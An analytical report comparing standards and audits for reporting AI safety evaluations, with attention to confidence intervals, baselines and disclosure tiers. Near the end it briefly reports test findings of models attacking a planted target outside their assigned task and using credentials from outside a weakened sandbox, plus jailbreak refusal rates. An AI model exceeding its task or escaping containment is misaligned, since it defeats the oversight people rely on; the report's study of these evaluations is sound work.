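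Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both average 70%. In five runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only 17%. A business would prefer the first agent because it could learn which tasks not to assign to the agent. For a dangerous capability, the second agent is the greater concern, because someone with five attempts at each task would succeed at least once on 99.8% of tasks with the second agent, but on only 70% with the first.

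The researchers at Princeton University also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the range of severity among failures, because an average gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as a deleted database. In their tests, accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary and say they used a limited set of benchmarks. The request for repeated runs doesn't depend on these findings, because a single run can't show how much a model's answers vary.

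Civil rights and civil society groups also responded to the draft. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders can read only those their writers released and can't easily tell whether AI developers objected.

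There appears to be no final version of the draft. The NIST centre that wrote it has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### Guidance for outside testers

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability, and still cites the NIST text as a draft.

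The guidance goes further than STREAM on planning a test. It advises evaluators to consider whether a benchmark has enough questions, which they can assess with a power analysis. It also advises them to balance statistical power against cost when they choose the number of questions and attempts. Baselines such as human scores should be statistically robust. Evaluators who let an AI model grade the answers should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. If they adjust their prompts or scoring rules, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

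Interpreting results is outside the guidance's scope. Its sections run from setting objectives to finding errors in the test, and none corresponds to the part of NIST's draft on analysis and reporting. An outside tester might therefore plan a test with adequate power and still need advice from elsewhere on presenting the result.

It also excludes uplift studies and refers readers to RAND, a research organisation, for advice on designing them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, and McCaslin and colleagues describe it as a checklist for conducting rigorous evaluations that also includes advice on reporting. RAND advises evaluators to register their analysis in advance, specify their prompting techniques and computing budgets, and provide baseline scores for comparison. This advice applies to how evaluators run a test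 as well as what they disclose, so an evaluator that didn't register its analysis can't comply just by disclosing that.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Canada's guidance, from ISED, is part of a series by members of the same network and applies to every kind of evaluator. ISED proposes that evaluators report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts matters most for outside testers, because readers may not know their relationship with the developer. In a model report, the conflict is usually obvious because the developer is testing its own product.

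ISED favours openness by default but supports withholding some material. Instead of publishing dangerous test questions, it recommends that evaluators describe how they built and validated them, and perhaps publish artificial examples. Harmless questions may need to be withheld too, because developers may train later models on published ones, and those models would then score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, and notes that evaluators disagree about how much.

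The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is more restrictive. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biological tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, profile of any participants, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
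| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation, techniques used to improve the model's performance |
| 3 | Those who must act on it, such as the model's developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The public tier includes an explanation of how the evaluator calculated its results, detailed enough for readers to assess them critically. It doesn't mention confidence intervals. Statistical power appears only among the limitations a report should acknowledge, so a company could follow this advice by writing that its sample was small.

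The guidance also lets developers vary how much they disclose depending on the result. Some experts the Forum cites want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. There is a sound security reason for this, but the public would then see the fullest evidence for the most reassuring results. Anyone judging the quality of reporting from public documents would also find less detail about the most dangerous models, even if their tests were equally good.

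### EvalCards

Academic researchers have proposed a much shorter format. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how evaluations are reported and sorted the problems into three kinds: readers can't reproduce the results, can't find or understand them, or can't hold anyone responsible for them. Each EvalCard lists the kinds of input and languages tested, the capability and safety benchmarks with their metrics and prompting methods, and any outside risk assessments. Under the proposal, developers should also give readers a way to challenge a claim and name the team that will respond. EvalCards are separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues.

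The example cards show that the format can expose missing information. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, the metric is missing for six of the eleven capability results, and the safety section is empty. But the cards have no column for uncertainty, so a developer could complete one with scores alone. The card for OLMo 2, another open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 without an interval or the number of questions. Dhar and colleagues wanted the cards to be easy to write and read, but a column for the standard error would add little work for developers.

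### How the standards compare

The next table covers the statistical content of the standards. For the NIST draft and RAND's paper, a dash means the point does not appear in the accounts cited above.

| Standard | Uncertainty | Number of runs | Reason for sample size | Effect size | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Required | Required for full credit | Not required | Not required | Human scores, or a reason and an alternative |
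| NIST draft | Intervals or standard errors | A setting to choose | — | — | — |
| International Network | No section on analysis | Balance against cost | Power analysis suggested | Interpretation out of scope | Advised for some purposes |
| Canada | Intervals for almost all tests | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Results of other models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not requested | Not requested | Low power is a limitation to report | Not requested | Human scores, in studies with participants |
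| RAND | — | — | — | — | Comparative scores |
| EvalCards | No field | No field | No field | No field | No field |

The standards also differ in whom they address and in how anyone could check a report.

| Standard | Pre-registration | Intended user | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | State whether it happened | Developers and outside reviewers | Reviewers score the report; a third party attests to withheld details |
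| NIST draft | — | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Published results for each question, and transcripts |
| International Network | Define beforehand what the test measures | Third-party evaluators | Human checks on automated grading |
| Canada | Not requested | All evaluators | Replication where feasible |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not requested | Evaluators of biological risk | Trusted networks see more than the public |
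| RAND | Register the analysis | Evaluators of general-purpose models | — |
| EvalCards | No field | Developers | Outside assessments and a procedure for challenges |

STREAM is the only one of these standards with a scoring system, so adherence to it can be measured. None of the standards gives a reviewer the right to demand missing information. Legal requirements, such as those behind the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, differ on this point.

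### Uncertainty without effect size

STREAM and ISED ask for the uncertainty of each score, but not for the size of the difference between scores or the uncertainty of that difference. In STREAM's examples, an imaginary model's interval runs from 42.1% to 52.5%, and the interval for 15 experts runs from 51.7% to 72.3%. If both took the same test, a reader who relied on ISED's rough check might see no reason to rank the experts above the model, because the intervals overlap slightly. But the gap is 14.7 points, and a standard calculation from the published figures gives it an interval of about 3 to 26 points in the experts' favour. The difference is statistically significant, though it could be either trivial or very large.

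In the same example, stronger elicitation changes the conclusion. It raises the model's score to 63.7% (interval 58.9% to 68.5%), which is 1.7 points above the experts' score. The interval for that gap runs from about 10 points behind the experts to 13 points ahead. The paper's results table lists how many points each change added but gives no interval for any of the gains.

Readers can't do this calculation properly for two models that answered the same questions, because STREAM doesn't require developers to report the correlation between the models' scores or the paired difference. Miller recommends publishing both, and readers could calculate both if developers published results for each question, as NIST's draft suggests. A developer could list which questions each model got right without publishing the questions, so readers could make these comparisons even for a test with dangerous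 content.

For large benchmarks, a missing comparison can matter more than a missing confidence interval. FedScoop reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre at NIST. The best models answer about 67% correctly, and the simple formula gives a margin of about four points. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Narrowing the interval would not answer that question, because the score includes no comparison with novices working without a model.

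Uplift studies make that comparison directly, but the standards give the least help with reporting them. STREAM's criteria are for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues caution that meeting them isn't sufficient for an uplift study, and they offer only preliminary guidance on such studies in an appendix. The International Network excludes uplift studies. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the participants' scores but share the detailed methods only within trusted networks or keep them entirely private. Readers could then calculate the difference between two groups but might not learn how the researchers assigned participants or graded their work.

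### Conflicts between the standards

The guidance conflicts most on how much interpretation of results to publish. STREAM has five criteria for interpretation in the public report, and for full credit the developer must explain how much each test contributed to its conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing detailed interpretation only with trusted networks. The two also differ on elicitation. STREAM calls for a highly detailed public account of the prompting, tools and resource limits, while the Forum puts these details in its second, non-public tier. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publishing them, and suggests that companies could at least publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

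Proposals also differ, though less sharply, on how specific a standard should be. ISED warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation, and wants templates to stay flexible. McCaslin and colleagues think vague questions make superficial compliance easier, so they replaced them with specific ones. For example, instead of asking whether a report describes how the test was developed, they ask whether it states the question writers' expertise. This makes adherence easier to measure. But a specific rule can still have gaps, as the criterion on uncertainty does, and a developer that follows it exactly has little reason to look for them.

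STREAM's rule on attestation could settle much of the dispute over secrecy. A developer could keep hazardous details within a trusted network, as the Forum advises, and still earn full credit if a member of that network examined them and signed a statement for the public report. This would require an institute with the time and expertise to review the evidence before release, and a developer willing to publish the institute's statement. The rule would not cover material a company withholds only for commercial reasons, unless the company could show its proprietary methods were too sensitive to publish.

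## What audits of published reports have found

Reviewers audit a model report by checking it against a reporting standard to see which required details it includes. In October 2025, two months after the STREAM standard appeared, three of its authors used it to audit reporting on chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

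### How reviewers score a report

Reed and colleagues considered only public reports on frontier models from companies that had voluntarily committed to test for chemical and biological risk. Each report also had to contain information that STREAM covers. They used one report per company and, for practical reasons, stopped at three. A company that published nothing on such tests, or only a sentence or two, could not qualify, so the sample excluded the worst reporters. The scores therefore describe some of the best reporting of spring 2025, and an industry average would have been lower.

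The reviewers scored each benchmark separately on five of STREAM's six groups of criteria, and scored each report once on the sixth, which covers interpreting results. They left out uplift studies and red teaming (attempts by people to provoke harmful behaviour), which STREAM does not yet cover.

For each criterion, a reviewer lists the required details, notes where the report gives them, and rates the criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". For example, a report that gives a labelled 95% interval but omits the number of runs partially satisfies the criterion on uncertainty. Reed and colleagues gave the top rating to reports with "all or most" of the details needed for full credit, which leaves room for judgement.

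Two of the three assessors scored most benchmarks independently and wrote a short reason for each decision. All three then met to compare scores, usually reached consensus, and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Because time was short, only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report, so the group was less likely to catch an oversight there.

Finally, the reviewers sent each company's safety team a summary of the scores and considered any objections before finalising them. Companies have more reason to point out details the reviewers missed than to point out undeserved credit, so the errors that remain probably favour the developers.

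The paper's main text doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed. All the reviewers helped write STREAM, so they know what each criterion is meant to capture, but outsiders might give different scores even where the reviewers agreed. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the scores.

### Three reports from before the standard

OpenAI released its report on 16 April 2025, Anthropic on 22 May and Google DeepMind on 27 June. STREAM came out in August, so none of the companies could have followed the published standard. The study provides a baseline for comparison with later reports, but it can't show whether STREAM changed anything.

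Reed and colleagues took the best score that any benchmark in any report earned on each of 23 criteria. (The total is 23 rather than 28 apparently because some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.) The best score was full credit on eight criteria, partial credit on another eight, and no credit on the remaining seven. No company published a report with this combination of scores. Under STREAM's points system, they add up to 12 out of 23, so a developer that matched the best reporting on every criterion would have earned about half the available points.

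The individual reports did worse. The table shows the results the paper gives for particular benchmarks. The counts combine full and partial credit, so the last column gives the range of possible adherence scores, from all partial credit to all full credit.

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met | Possible adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 28% to 55% |
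| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 18% to 36% |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench questions (biology research), its best result | 11 of 23 | 24% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a weapons-knowledge test, its best results | 5 of 19 | 13% to 26% |

Two of the totals appear to be swapped. Under STREAM's exemptions, 23 criteria should apply to an open-ended test with a human baseline and 20 to a multiple-choice test with one. The paper gives 20 for OpenAI's open-ended test and 23 for Anthropic's LAB-Bench questions, which are normally multiple choice. Swapping the totals would put Anthropic's best result ahead of OpenAI's, so the order of the top two is not very reliable. Google would rank lower either way.

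Much of the missing information would have been easy for the companies to include. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could often copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper into its report.

No report met even the minimum for the other seven criteria. The paper discusses three of them: giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. An example question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic's report described its 33 questions on biological weapons as covering knowledge of such weapons and specific steps in making them, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Anthropic might have worried that publishing a question would help an attacker or that the question would end up in training data. Reed and colleagues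 argue that the company could have blacked out the sensitive words, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4, and that publishing one question would cause little contamination.

They also suggest that companies may have kept elicitation details private because those details were commercially valuable or could help attackers. In either case, they recommend an outside attestation like the one STREAM provides for sensitive details.

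Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the third omission. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine to change its overall conclusion. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh all its evidence together. They ask only that it list publicly, in advance, the results that would suggest a much higher risk than expected. The company could still depart from the list, but readers would be able to see when it did.

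### The virology test

All three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the scores, but it was also the only one that left out the human expert baseline. None of the three therefore showed readers both how the model compared with experts and how uncertain its score was.

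Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the new model had reached a worrying level of capability. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with expert scores from published papers. The model scored above the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the new chart that one comparison is unfair to the experts. The virology experts answered a harder version of the test than the model did.

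The version of a test can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. OpenAI's report used a "single select" version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

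Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is possible, but 59% would be a low ceiling unless many of the questions were ambiguous in that format. The tie could also be due to chance. If each version had about 322 questions, as the current one does, and the two models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +5 points for the tie and from about +4 to +14 for the nine-point gain in the harder format. The gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the test could have missed a modest improvement in the easier format. If OpenAI had printed the interval for the tie, readers would have had less reason to take the tie as evidence that nothing had changed.

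OpenAI did name the format it used. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have described its choice as a departure from that method. The two versions also had slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for clearly explaining that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers in ProtocolQA.

The case also shows the limits of an adherence score. OpenAI's report would have scored higher if it had explained the format more fully, but only a harder test revealed the improvement in o3.

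### Nine companies graded by a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less detail. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for the Summer edition, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The risk assessment area covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how those capabilities are elicited, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

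| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

The evidence given to the panel contains no details of chemical or biological safety tests by the four companies that received an F, and nothing on how they elicited dangerous capabilities. Their reports would have contained almost nothing to score against STREAM. This suggests that Reed and colleagues' sample was probably far from typical, although the index examined models released later.

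The panel placed Google DeepMind slightly behind the other leaders on the detail in its model cards. The institute also found no mention of any of the nine companies commissioning outside experts to verify its own dangerous-capability tests. Some companies let outsiders run separate tests, but these don't check the company's own figures, so readers depend on the model report for those.

The panel found that no company ran an uplift trial on its flagship model, but the index assessed only one model per company. For Anthropic, that was Claude Opus 4.7. The company had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, as the institute's own evidence records, and on Claude Mythos Preview. The finding is correct for the selected models, but readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had stopped running uplift trials.

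The index defines 37 indicators, and none of the definitions mentions uncertainty or effect sizes. Its grades therefore show which companies test and disclose more, but not how well they report statistics. A company could improve its grade by testing for more kinds of danger or hiring more outside testers and still publish every score without a standard error.

A graded index is also less exact than an adherence score. The institute set no fixed weights, so one reviewer could give the most weight to elicitation and another to outside testing. Not every reviewer graded every area. The final grade is an average, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed. The index also lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

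The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It surveyed the companies to fill some of the gaps, and five of the nine answered. A low grade may still mean either that a company ran few tests or that it ran many and described them badly. An adherence score is narrower because it measures only the description.

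### Monitoring thousands of results

Software can check far more results than a panel can. The monitoring tool that Reuel and colleagues described in June 2026 covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, though the body of the paper gives a slightly higher number of results. The results come from developers and outside testers, and most are not safety results from model reports.

The tool takes results from a shared repository, which volunteers and automatic converters fill from testing software and public leaderboards. It matches different names for the same model or benchmark, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model. It then checks each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method for the settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests it looks for only two settings, temperature and maximum answer length. For tests of agents it also looks for the evaluation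 plan and its limits. Separately, it checks 28 items of documentation for each benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations.

| What the tool checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one required setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Combinations lacking the maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Combinations lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent tests lacking an evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
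| Median share of documentation items present | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. This comparison is fairer than most because it holds the model and the benchmark constant.

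But a blank entry may mean either that the developer never published the temperature or that the repository took only the score from a document that also gave the temperature. Reuel and colleagues describe the gaps as properties of the public record, though they concede that the repository is incomplete and that the results it lacks probably differ systematically from those it contains. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to read the original documents for a random sample of blank entries.

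The median documentation score of 10.7%, or three items out of 28, is especially sensitive to how the tool collects information. The tool gets most of this information from automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and the median is low mainly because 424 of the 635 benchmarks had no such description. In the paper's example of GPT-5, benchmarks with a description scored 93% for completeness and those without one scored 11%. Generating the missing descriptions from existing papers could raise the median sharply, even if the benchmarks' creators published nothing new.

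The tool can also detect whether different organisations get the same score, which readers can't tell from a single report. In 94 of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than five percentage points. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three sources. Differences in settings may explain much of this, but readers can't check when reports omit the settings.

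Some disagreement is inevitable, though, and the five-point limit doesn't adjust for the size of the test. Suppose two organisations each run the same 100 questions once, with identical settings, on a model whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 34% of the time through chance alone. With 1,000 questions, they will do so less than 1% of the time. A limit based on the standard error of the difference would flag fewer disagreements due to chance on small tests and more real ones on large tests.

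The monitoring's headline findings don't measure how often a score came with a confidence interval. A complete record also doesn't show that a test was good, and Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of rigorous evaluation. The tool therefore gives no letter grades or pass marks, but they admit they can't prevent the misreading.

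### Statistics in benchmark papers

The most direct count of statistical practice is in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), which reviewed 445 academic papers that each introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Only 16.0% of them (about 71 papers) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline.

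The team began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, an AI model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a set of questions about each paper.

The 16% figure is generous because any kind of uncertainty estimate counted. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of good practice, partly because its creators reported standard deviations over several runs. An interval based only on these standard deviations would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, as in STREAM's own example.

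That uncertainty is also harder to calculate than the usual formulas make it seem. Miller's method treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a larger population. Only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Most creators chose questions by topic or by rule, or took whatever data was available. For most of these benchmarks, a standard error would rest on an assumption that their creators hadn't tried to meet. It would still be better than a score alone, because it shows the least uncertainty a reader should expect from a test of that size.

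Unlike Reed and colleagues, Bean and colleagues published a measure of how well their reviewers agreed. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and the team calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two reviewers agreed, and $k$ is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed as often as expected if both picked answers at random, and 1 means they always agreed. The average kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which corresponds to agreement on 76% of papers for a yes-or-no question, or 68% for a question with three possible answers, as in STREAM's scoring.

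Disagreement on this scale could badly distort the count of a rare practice. If the question about statistics had only average agreement, and each reviewer made independent mistakes equally often in both directions, each would be wrong about 14% of papers. A true rate of 3% would then be enough to produce an observed 16%. The real rate is probably much closer to 16%, because it is easier to see whether a paper contains error bars than to judge whether its central concept has a widely accepted definition. Agreement figures for each question would settle the matter, and future audits of model reports could publish them with little extra work.

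Bean and colleagues studied papers about benchmarks, not developers' model reports, and they note that their search would have missed tests that companies released without peer review. Their 16% figure therefore does not estimate how often developers report uncertainty. It does show that researchers who build these tests rarely reported uncertainty, and that peer reviewers at leading conferences regularly accepted papers that left it out.

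## Whether developers' reports have changed since the standards appeared

Advice to AI developers on reporting uncertainty appeared in Miller's paper in 2024, STREAM in August 2025, NIST's draft in January 2026 and the International Network's guidance in July 2026. Developers were publishing safety tests well before STREAM. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for example, covered testing by outside red teams and evaluations of severe risks. The standards therefore didn't prompt developers to start publishing such reports, but they might explain changes in what the reports contain.

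The audit by Reed and colleagues covers three reports from spring 2025, just before STREAM appeared. The comparison below takes that audit as its starting point and sets it beside 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is an informal reading of a few tests, and it can't show how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have reported since the audit.

### One virology test in 2025 and 2026

SecureBio's virology test is the easiest to follow over time. All three companies used a version of it in spring 2025, and OpenAI used it again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first three rows come from Reed and colleagues and the last from OpenAI's report on Astra.

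| Model report | Date | Labelled interval for the model's score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None in the text | Yes, with no interval in the text |

Thirteen months after STREAM appeared, OpenAI still reported Astra's score of 55.78% without an interval in its text. OpenAI also plots the score, and STREAM accepts an interval on a clearly labelled graph, so an auditor would have to check the chart too. An interval would not have changed the conclusion, because the margin with 322 questions is about five points either way and the score is well above the expert threshold of 31%.

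OpenAI has improved other parts of its reporting. For Astra, it switched from the single-answer format it had used for o3 to SecureBio's preferred format, and it explained the scoring rule. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally in 2025. The company now publishes a threshold for each biological test and explains where it came from.

None of the 2025 reports stated what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. OpenAI's remark that further laboratory studies might change its High rating for Astra comes close to meeting STREAM's minimum for this criterion. Reporting on elicitation, which the 2025 reports also failed to describe in full, has improved less. OpenAI writes that it tried several methods, including scaffolding and prompting, but its descriptions of the four laboratory-skills tests don't include the prompts or resource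 limits.

Readers of the Astra report can also compare OpenAI's virology score with an outsider's. SecureBio ran its own test on a pre-release version and got 57.8%, leaving out the questions that Astra refused. OpenAI reported 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct, so Astra must have refused about 7% of the questions and answered about 60% of the rest correctly. The two-point gap between that 60% and SecureBio's score is well within what chance could produce on a test of this size. SecureBio's result makes a serious error in OpenAI's figure less likely, although it was not a formal check of OpenAI's work.

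### Where OpenAI reports intervals

OpenAI reports labelled 95% confidence intervals for its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training. On cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks (88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so the improvement on this set of prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

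The next table summarises what OpenAI's text discloses about these tests and the four biological ones.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Items | Answers per item | Interval for the score | Interval for the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | Not stated | None | None |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | Not stated | None | None |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Probably 32 | None | None |
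| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Not stated | None | None |
| Jailbreaks, each category | Not stated, probably about 400 | Not stated | 95%, method not named | No human baseline |

The figure of 32 comes from an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, where OpenAI labels the tacit knowledge score "cons@32", which normally means taking the most common of 32 answers to each question. OpenAI labels the other three scores "pass@1", the success rate on a single attempt. These may be averages over several attempts, since 41.36% of ProtocolQA's 108 questions is 44.67, not a whole number, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made.

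The figure of 400 jailbreak prompts is inferred from the widths of the intervals. All ten scores for the two smaller models also correspond to whole numbers out of 400. If 400 is right, the intervals make almost no allowance for related prompts. AI models wrote the prompts, so some may be variations on the same idea. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

OpenAI also seems to have used two methods to calculate the intervals in the same table. The interval for GPT-6 Sol's score of 90.5% on severe violence extends 3.4 points down and 2.6 points up, an asymmetry typical of Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. The interval for Astra's 91.5% extends 3.1 points down and 2.9 up, which is closer to what the normal approximation or a bootstrap would give. The choice of method changes the limits by less than a point here but would matter more on a small test. A label that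 gives only the confidence level wouldn't show which method OpenAI used.

Intervals would have been more useful for the biological tests, because OpenAI compares those scores with thresholds. Counting refusals as correct, OpenAI found Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests. Two of these results are clear. Astra scored well above the threshold on the virology test. The other clear result is on TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. Even if Astra got all three right or all three wrong on every protocol, so that the test amounted to only 52 observations, the interval would run from about 50% to 75%, still above the threshold of 36.4%.

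The other two results are less certain. Astra's adjusted score of 45.37% on ProtocolQA has a Wilson interval of about 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold of 54%. Its adjusted score of 90% on tacit knowledge has an interval of about 80% to 95%, with the lower end roughly at the threshold of 80%. OpenAI's count of three could therefore plausibly have been two or four, even before allowing for uncertainty in the thresholds. This probably didn't matter for Astra, because the decision to treat it as High was cautious, but it could matter for a model nearer the boundary.

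Elsewhere, OpenAI often says whether a difference is statistically significant without giving the figures. In the appendix, it dismisses GPT-6 Sol's worse result on extremism and two worse results for GPT-6 Luna as not statistically significant. It usually reports gains without mentioning a test, as when it writes that GPT-6 Sol scores higher than its predecessor in all six categories of safety for users under 18. Applying the test mainly to bad results gives readers too favourable a picture, because a small gain is as likely to be due to chance as a small loss.

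### A correction within a week

OpenAI also revised its report on Astra six days after releasing it on 3 September 2026, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

This affects, for example, the results of a "honeypot" test, in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI now warns that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks. The warning is sound, but the text gives neither the number of attempts nor an upper bound on the rate, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is even for this task. OpenAI's change log describes the revision but doesn't give a reason for it.

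Later in September, OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted attacks was 59.6%. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier and newer reports generally aren't comparable, because its tests, graders and policies change. A study of reporting over time can avoid this problem by comparing what companies disclose instead of how their models score.

### Anthropic's uneven practice

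Although Miller works at Anthropic, the company's later reports follow his advice only in part. It didn't define the ± figures for its acquisition trial in May 2025, and its text on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave no intervals for the long virology tasks. Its September report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins of error for most safety scores, but not for scores of 0% or 100%.

Anthropic writes in the summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 report, also from September, that the model's results on election integrity were slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". A few sentences earlier, it reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests without mentioning a margin. Readers of the summary can't tell whether that drop was larger than the margin or whether Anthropic left the comparison out.

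Anthropic released a newer model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and some of its tests are large enough for readers to estimate the uncertainty themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a simple calculation giving an interval of about 6 to 11 points. Help Net Security also describes the difference as a 10.2% relative increase, which readers could mistake for 10.2 points. The same result means that Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5.

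In another test, Anthropic placed models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance. But if the scenarios are independent, Mythos 5.2's true rate could be from about 1.4 percentage points below Opus 5.5's to one point above it, so this test doesn't show which of the two is safer.

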